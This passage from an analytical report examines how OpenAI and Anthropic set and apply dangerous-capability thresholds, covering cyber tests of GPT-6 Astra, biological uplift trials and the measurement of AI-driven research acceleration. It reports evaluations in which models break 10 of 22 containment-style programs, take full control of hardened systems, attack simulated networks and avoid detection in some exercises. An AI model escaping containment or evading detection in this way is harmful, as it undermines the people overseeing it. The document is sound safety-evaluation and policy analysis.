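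The 2025 framework called for more than this. In it, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but the update wasn't ready. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

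This partial pause satisfied the framework only if the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. The company accepted real costs and delays. But outsiders can't easily check a promise to halt until a standard exists if the developer can write the standard while development continues.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

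### The evidence and its targets

OpenAI combined automated tests with expert judgement. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the test uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, and Astra may have learned about some of them in training, which makes the score weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

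Another internal test used 22 pieces of software inspired by the kinds OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra broke 10 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. This layer of protection was much less effective against Astra, but OpenAI places further barriers around such software, so the result doesn't show that Astra could escape.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build of a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra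 started with a limited account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

The missing protections could have invalidated the browser result, but OpenAI got good evidence about a hardened target by repeating the test on the version people use.

Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

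Both sets of results can be right if Irregular's "fully hardened" is a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". If OpenAI had adopted the stricter standard, Irregular's tests would have been evidence against the designation. The designation also depends on how strictly "many" and "critical systems" are interpreted. OpenAI's threat model includes disruption of industrial equipment and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems, while the published successes mostly concern general-purpose software. Flaws in such widely used software matter almost everywhere, so the designation seems reasonable, but it required a judgement about how far the results extend that no score could have settled.

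### The same model with different access

After the designation, OpenAI limited what most users could do with Astra. The model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated filters called classifiers add further protection, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a more restrictive version.

Approved defenders can apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of these limits. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited. It completed 2.4% of them under the standard settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue. An attacker with an ordinary account therefore gets far less from the model than one might expect from its Critical rating. Someone who stole the weights would not face the filters or the account checks.

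The limits also hinder defenders, because a maintainer often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will prioritize fixing it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies. This is a reason to keep the threshold high. If "hardened" covered almost any updated system, the safeguards would start earlier and slow more of the people who repair software.

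OpenAI released two more models on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform the Critical judgement from those included only for information. Critical is the highest level, so the rating, like a saturated test, can no longer distinguish OpenAI's strongest hacking model from its successors.

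### Simulated networks without defenders

Taking over an organisation is a different task from finding a flaw in a browser. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model starts with some access and has to reach a distant goal. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps. An updated version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

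Those networks were small, and AISI notes that they lacked security staff, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. Such a penalty could greatly reduce a model's chance of finishing a long attack. If a model never failed a step, but each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a team that then shut it out, it would finish only about 19% of the time.

AISI later built a harder range called Zero Energy, after consulting the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stricter protections and no route to the goal planned in advance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives these results:

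| Model | Tests completed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 12 | Not reported |

These results fit the part of the Critical threshold that covers novel attacks carried out from start to finish, for which OpenAI's September evidence was more limited. The fall in cost also matters, because a criminal who could afford ten attempts with GPT-6 Astra could afford about 25 with its successor, although both models have the same rating.

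However, Zero Energy had no security team on duty either, and it was smaller than a typical corporate network. A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, though the models obtained no login details from those resources. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them.

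Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would achieve that less than 5% of the time. But repeated tests on one network provide little evidence about how success varies between networks. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in avoiding detection, which gives some reason for caution. A range with defenders who respond would better test whether a model can attack an organisation that is watching for attacks.

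### When the defences change

Models that threaten hardened systems can also help secure them. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform, and fixed several real problems. After its tests on the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had Astra report the flaws it had found and propose repairs, then passed the findings to the maintainers.

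Finding a flaw doesn't immediately make anyone safer, though. All but one of the flaws found in OpenAI's test of 22 pieces of containment software were zero-days, and the company was still disclosing them when it published the results. Even after maintainers release a fix, each organisation stays exposed until it installs the update.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public, so a rise in known flaws doesn't by itself mean that attacks are becoming more common. A threshold should depend on how many of the systems that attackers want to reach still have flaws that a model can find and use.

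After these changes, whether a model meets a threshold for "hardened" targets can depend on which versions of the targets are tested. Suppose a policy applies to any model that can break into at least 50 of 100 hardened systems, and a model breaks into 60 of them in March. By September the maintainers have fixed many flaws, and the same model can break into only 30 of the updated systems. It can still break into 60 of the March versions, which some organisations still run.

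The model is above the threshold if "hardened" means the March versions, but below it if the word means the current versions. For systems in use, the result depends on how many are out of date. If 40% are, the model's success rate is 42%. If 70% are, the rate rises to 51%, which puts the model back above the threshold.

A fixed set of targets is useful for comparing models, because a higher score can't come from weaker defences. It becomes a poor guide to risk as the targets age, and new models may learn the targets' vulnerabilities in training. Current versions of the targets are better for testing what a model could do to a well-run organisation. Policy writers should also include the older systems that hospitals, utilities and other important targets still run, weighted by the harm an attack could cause.

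Whichever targets a developer chooses, it should state the date, their versions and settings, and whether anyone is defending them. It should also test the model again before relaxing any safeguards. Maintainers may have fixed every flaw Astra found, but that wouldn't make Astra less capable under the Critical threshold, which concerns a model's ability to find new ones. A developer could reasonably lower the rating if the model repeatedly failed against current systems despite a serious effort to make it succeed.

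## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds: whose ability is raised, and compared with what

Testers can't let volunteers make a real biological weapon, whereas OpenAI's experts could let Astra attack a real browser because the attack stayed on their own machines. The weapons thresholds also mostly describe what a person could do with a model's help, so testers have to decide whose ability to measure and what that person would have used without the model.

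### The people in the thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, while its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist.

Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, whose main obstacle is missing expertise. A team without money or training would fail for many reasons, so a model that supplied only expertise wouldn't be enough for it to succeed. A government that could hire the specialist wouldn't need the model.

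The threshold also depends on how many specialists there are. If there were many thousands rather than the hundreds Anthropic suggests, the team could probably recruit one, and a model that replaced one would remove a much smaller obstacle. If there were only five, a model might have to outperform nearly everyone in the field to meet the threshold.

The threshold could become impossible to cross if new models weren't compared with a world that has only 2023's AI. Once every team had a strong model, a developer could argue that nobody needed the specialist any more, so its next model wasn't replacing anyone.

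Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called the replacement of scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried that the new wording excluded other routes. For example, a model might greatly speed up a team that already had its specialist, which could be very dangerous even though the model wouldn't be replacing anyone.

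OpenAI's two levels also separate known threats from novel ones, but they treat experts differently.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with | Developer's planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could be catastrophic | Not stated | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards |
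| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release, plus security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Designing and deploying a new weapon | The best AI of 2023 | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a regulated or new one | Not stated | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

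One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is by helping an expert, while Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns help given to a team without one. A model that made experts far more capable but couldn't replace them might therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Anthropic's. The other way to reach OpenAI's level involves no human help, so a trial that compares groups of people can't test it.

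### Uplift is a difference between two groups

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it. Testers usually measure it with a randomised trial, in which they divide similar people into two groups by chance and give the model to only one group.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task with ordinary internet access and six succeed, while 15 of another 100 succeed with both internet access and a model. The uplift is nine percentage points, and the model has made success 2.5 times as likely. Now suppose the first group had also been allowed to use last year's model, and 12 had succeeded. The new model's uplift would then be only three points, and it would have made success 1.25 times as likely, even though the people using it did as well as before.

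The size of an uplift also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A rise from one success per 1,000 attempts to five is a larger ratio (fivefold) than a rise from 400 to 600 (1.5-fold), but it adds four successes rather than 200. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies which measure its threshold uses or how large the uplift has to be.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without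 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless kind of virus used in medicine. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

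The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Too few people finished for the trial to have had much chance of detecting a moderate effect, so its results don't show that the models were useless. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual success rates, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

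Other measures favoured the AI group. Novices did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

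The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large average uplift for novices using mid-2025 models in the laboratory. But a 2.6-fold uplift might still count as significant help, depending on the threshold. Hong and colleagues also did not test parts of Anthropic's first threshold, such as obtaining and using a weapon, because they supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A determined attacker might get more help from the models than the average volunteer did, and models have improved greatly since.

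### Novices on paper

Results from written tests in the same period were much more alarming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then tested how much of that ability novices could use. They gave 57 people written and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several AI models and others with only the internet.

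Accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the overall uplift at 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert results. That comparison may overstate the novices' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making the best use of them.

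The two studies used many of the same models, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. An expert who writes a test question has already worked out what to ask, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work that out themselves, recognise wrong answers and carry out the correct steps by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

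A high written score is therefore weak evidence of practical help, as with the chemistry exam discussed earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's mid-2026 model set new records on three benchmarks with its content filters off. These benchmarks measure what the model knows, but not how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers put too much weight on hands-on skill as a barrier, and that assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One person's success with an explosive shows little about how often novices would succeed in biology, but average success rates can understate the risk, since a catastrophe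 might need only one unusually persistent person. The trial also gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI grew cells on their own, a task thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic had to choose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before either study was finished. In May 2025 it released the model under ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. A rule it had adopted in 2024 called for those safeguards if it couldn't make a convincing case that the model was well short of the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

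Anthropic's own trials had contributed to the decision. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who used the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. Results from so few people couldn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but they could make it hard to argue that it was safely below it.

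OpenAI took a similar step that July with a model that could carry out tasks on a computer. The model's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, explains that the company treated the launch as High without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Participants in the laboratory trial had access to Opus 4, and the results were compatible with anything from no benefit to a substantial one. The trial therefore doesn't show that either company was wrong, and Anthropic would still have struggled to argue that its model was well below the threshold.

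The safeguards were less complete than the announcement suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic until April 2026, so for 11 months Anthropic's response to the threshold didn't cover everyone who could use its models. The gap probably mattered less than a similar one in the public product would have, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group.

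Anthropic has since defaulted to caution on known weapons. In its mid-2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, the company found it hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold, and said it would treat Mythos 5 as having passed unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable while the safeguards are already in place, because the company can focus its testing on questions that might change what it does.

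### Replacing a world-leading specialist

One question was whether Mythos 5 had crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise with a beneficial goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts judged the plans, and two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams.

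Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. It may well have done so, but all six teams used the model, so nobody can tell whether the specialists would have beaten the generalists if no team had used AI. With only six teams, generalists would also take the top two places by chance one time in five, even if a biologist's background made no difference. Nobody tested the teams' plans in a field.

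Anthropic also ran a trial in which five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Across its tests, Anthropic found the model weak at producing original ideas and judging a whole strategy. The model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel weapon. Mythos 5 might have crossed a threshold that counted help to experts, as one route to OpenAI's Critical level does. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* applies the same scale to a model trained for biological research and rates it High but below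 Critical.

Anthropic added safeguards despite the finding. It launched Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Those blocks would also have stopped many legitimate researchers, and Anthropic planned to give vetted users access through a separate programme. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies now make many decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold.

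Anthropic still thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it didn't believe such states were prioritising this. The weakness is awkward because this threshold concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security that would make even these attackers unlikely to succeed, but in its own plan it promises only to protect against this threat at least as well as ASL-3 does.

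Anthropic again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the case for this conclusion depended mostly on tests run with people. Such tests match the threshold more closely than a written exam does, but they are slow and hard to repeat for every model. With groups as small as those in the crop exercise, one unusually good team can also change the result.

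### No AI, old AI or the latest AI

These trials compare people who use the model with one of three main groups: people who have no AI, people who have the AI of a particular year, or people who have the best AI available today. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so in practice it is close to no AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the AI of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could already give therefore counts towards OpenAI's High level but not towards Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

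Suppose an attacker without AI has a 5% chance of success, each new model raises that chance by four percentage points, and a policy requires safeguards once a model adds at least ten points.

| Model | Attacker's chance | Added to no AI | Added to the second model, as a fixed-year baseline | Added to the previous best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 4 points | Not applicable | 4 points |
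| Second | 13% | 8 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Third | 17% | 12 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 20 points | 12 points | 4 points |

If the baseline is no AI, the third model crosses the threshold. If the baseline is fixed at the second model, the fifth is the first to cross. If each model is compared with the best one before it, no model ever crosses, even though the attacker's chance of success has risen fivefold. Alaga and Chen (2025) warned that comparisons with existing AI can normalise risk in this way, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

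A fixed baseline has practical problems too. Testers in 2030 may struggle to recreate the tools of 2021, since websites change and search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the participants' devices and network, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally to help them study. Laboratory equipment may also become cheaper or easier to use, in which case testers who compare new results with success rates recorded years earlier would wrongly credit the improvement to AI. They can avoid this by running both groups at the same time, with access to AI as the only difference.

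Today's best AI is easier to use as a baseline, and comparing against it shows what adding one more model would change. Developers sometimes need to know this, particularly when a rival has already released a similar model without safeguards.

### Rivals' models and added risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds, given the AI that others already offer. The case for focusing on it is that a developer can't control anything else. If an attacker can get equally good help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, blocking the same requests won't prevent the attack, but it will hinder legitimate biologists.

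This is a strong argument if the rival's model is as useful to an attacker, but two developers can both make it. Suppose two unguarded models would each raise an attacker's chance from 5% to 21%, and the attacker needs only one. Withdrawing just one model would leave the chance at 21%, so each developer can correctly calculate that its own marginal risk is zero. Withdrawing both would cut the chance by 16 percentage points. In practice, the models would differ and an attacker could combine their strengths, much as participants in both novice studies could use several models.

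OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement, but staying more protective is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. In that case, the main limit on any adjustment is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

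The clause changes how OpenAI responds when a model reaches a threshold, but not the threshold itself. A model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021 still counts as High, whatever rivals have released.

Anthropic has rules for arguing that a model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on the argument that its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body,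 must both approve the report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer.

These rules make it harder for the company to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit the total risk it can accept. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and costs no more to implement, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky noted that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

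A developer can report both risk against a fixed baseline and marginal risk, and according to Zvi, Anthropic did so in its August 2026 risk report. The fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a rival's release can't change the answer. Marginal risk becomes relevant when the developer then decides how to respond. Even then, a regulator has less reason to accept an argument based on marginal risk, because it can require every developer to add safeguards and so doesn't have to treat other models as beyond its control.

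## Thresholds for automating AI research

The environment for these thresholds is the developer's own organisation, including its researchers, computers, code and AI systems. If AI greatly sped up the organisation's research, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone had built safeguards for it. A developer can observe its own staff far more closely than it can observe an attacker, but it can only estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

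### From a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's first AI-research threshold, from October 2024, covered two abilities: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. Anthropic split them into separate thresholds in March 2025. That was sensible, because a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job wouldn't necessarily make the whole company much faster. Experienced researchers would still have to choose the experiments, and running them would still take computing power.

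Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both with a single working definition. A model would cross the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, because researchers who worked twice as fast with the same computers would make less than twice the progress.

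Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) settled on the rate of AI progress as its measure. It replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research.

Version 3.1 introduced the two ways of meeting the threshold that Anthropic still uses. The first is that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate, and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A doubling caused only by more staff or computing power wouldn't count. The threshold's general wording also mentions energy, robotics and weapons research, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

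Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. In a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled if that gain takes one year. An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. If compute still tripled, an 81-fold gain would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which normally takes three.

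Version 3.4 also fixed a problem with the baseline. Suppose ninefold yearly gains have been normal for years, but chips become scarce, and this year's gain would be only threefold without AI. AI's help restores it to ninefold. That equals two years of threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Version 3.1 could have counted this as dramatic acceleration, even though progress was no faster than before. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In this example, that would take an 81-fold gain in a year.

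Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The change makes sense, because steady progress isn't good evidence of that. But a company could hand most of its research to AI, lose much of its ability to check the work, and stay below the threshold as long as progress remained steady and the company still needed a few human researchers. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems is the only one that might cover this case.

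### Surveys and lines of code

The simplest way to find out how much AI helps an organisation is to ask its staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

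Another problem is that people can work much faster without producing much more of value. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR saw some reasons to think even these gains were overstated.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output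 would not by itself meet the threshold, because Anthropic rejected that interpretation in version 3.1.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside attempt to measure progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

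METR had data on unreleased models but did not have unrestricted use of those models or of Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers know roughly how much is missing but can't check the strongest part of the case.

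METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the improvement was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

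The choice of which Anthropic models to include also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with little other change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible. An outsider who tested only released models could therefore miss an acceleration already under way inside the company.

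METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because one of the two baselines is progress without AI. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. The actual rate would then be only about 1.7 times the rate without AI, which would fall short of version 3.4's requirement.

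### What a benchmark index measures about research

An index of well-specified tasks contains information about research as a whole, because Anthropic's staff and AI systems had to choose experiments, interpret the results and train a better model to raise the scores. If weak judgement or a shortage of computers had slowed that work, the scores would have risen more slowly. In this respect the index is a better measure than the amount of code written, which can rise without any progress in research.

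But we can't tell from the index whether the new models are improving equally fast at the less clearly defined parts of research, which affects how long the acceleration can last. In tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models were weaker where success depended on judgement, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is harder to train models to do. If people still have to make those choices, they could become the main limit on progress as AI speeds up everything else.

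The AECI's scale is also a problem because it measures benchmark performance in points, while Anthropic defines its threshold in terms of aggregate capabilities and illustrates it with effective compute. Doubling the points gained per year corresponds to an 81-fold gain in effective compute, instead of ninefold, only if each point requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. If points become easier to gain higher up the scale, progress can appear to accelerate even when effective compute is growing at its usual rate.

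A faster rise may also have causes other than AI-assisted research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In May, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it more likely that Anthropic had trained a much larger model, which would bring future gains forward without a lasting change in the pace. METR later had better data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

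### The July models and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic had already published its own estimate in August, in a public risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

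METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of exactly two. No available method can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish them. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

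METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The public evidence partly supports that view. The central estimate was slightly below two, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed AI had become important in sustaining it. A faster pace counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. There had been less time to establish either point by July than by October, when METR finished its work. Still, the case was close enough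 that a small change in the baseline could have reversed the answer.

### Crossing a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in the prospectus for its public share sale. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

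The system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the day before the filing. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the second route allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects, and the filing concerns the company's progress rather than one model.

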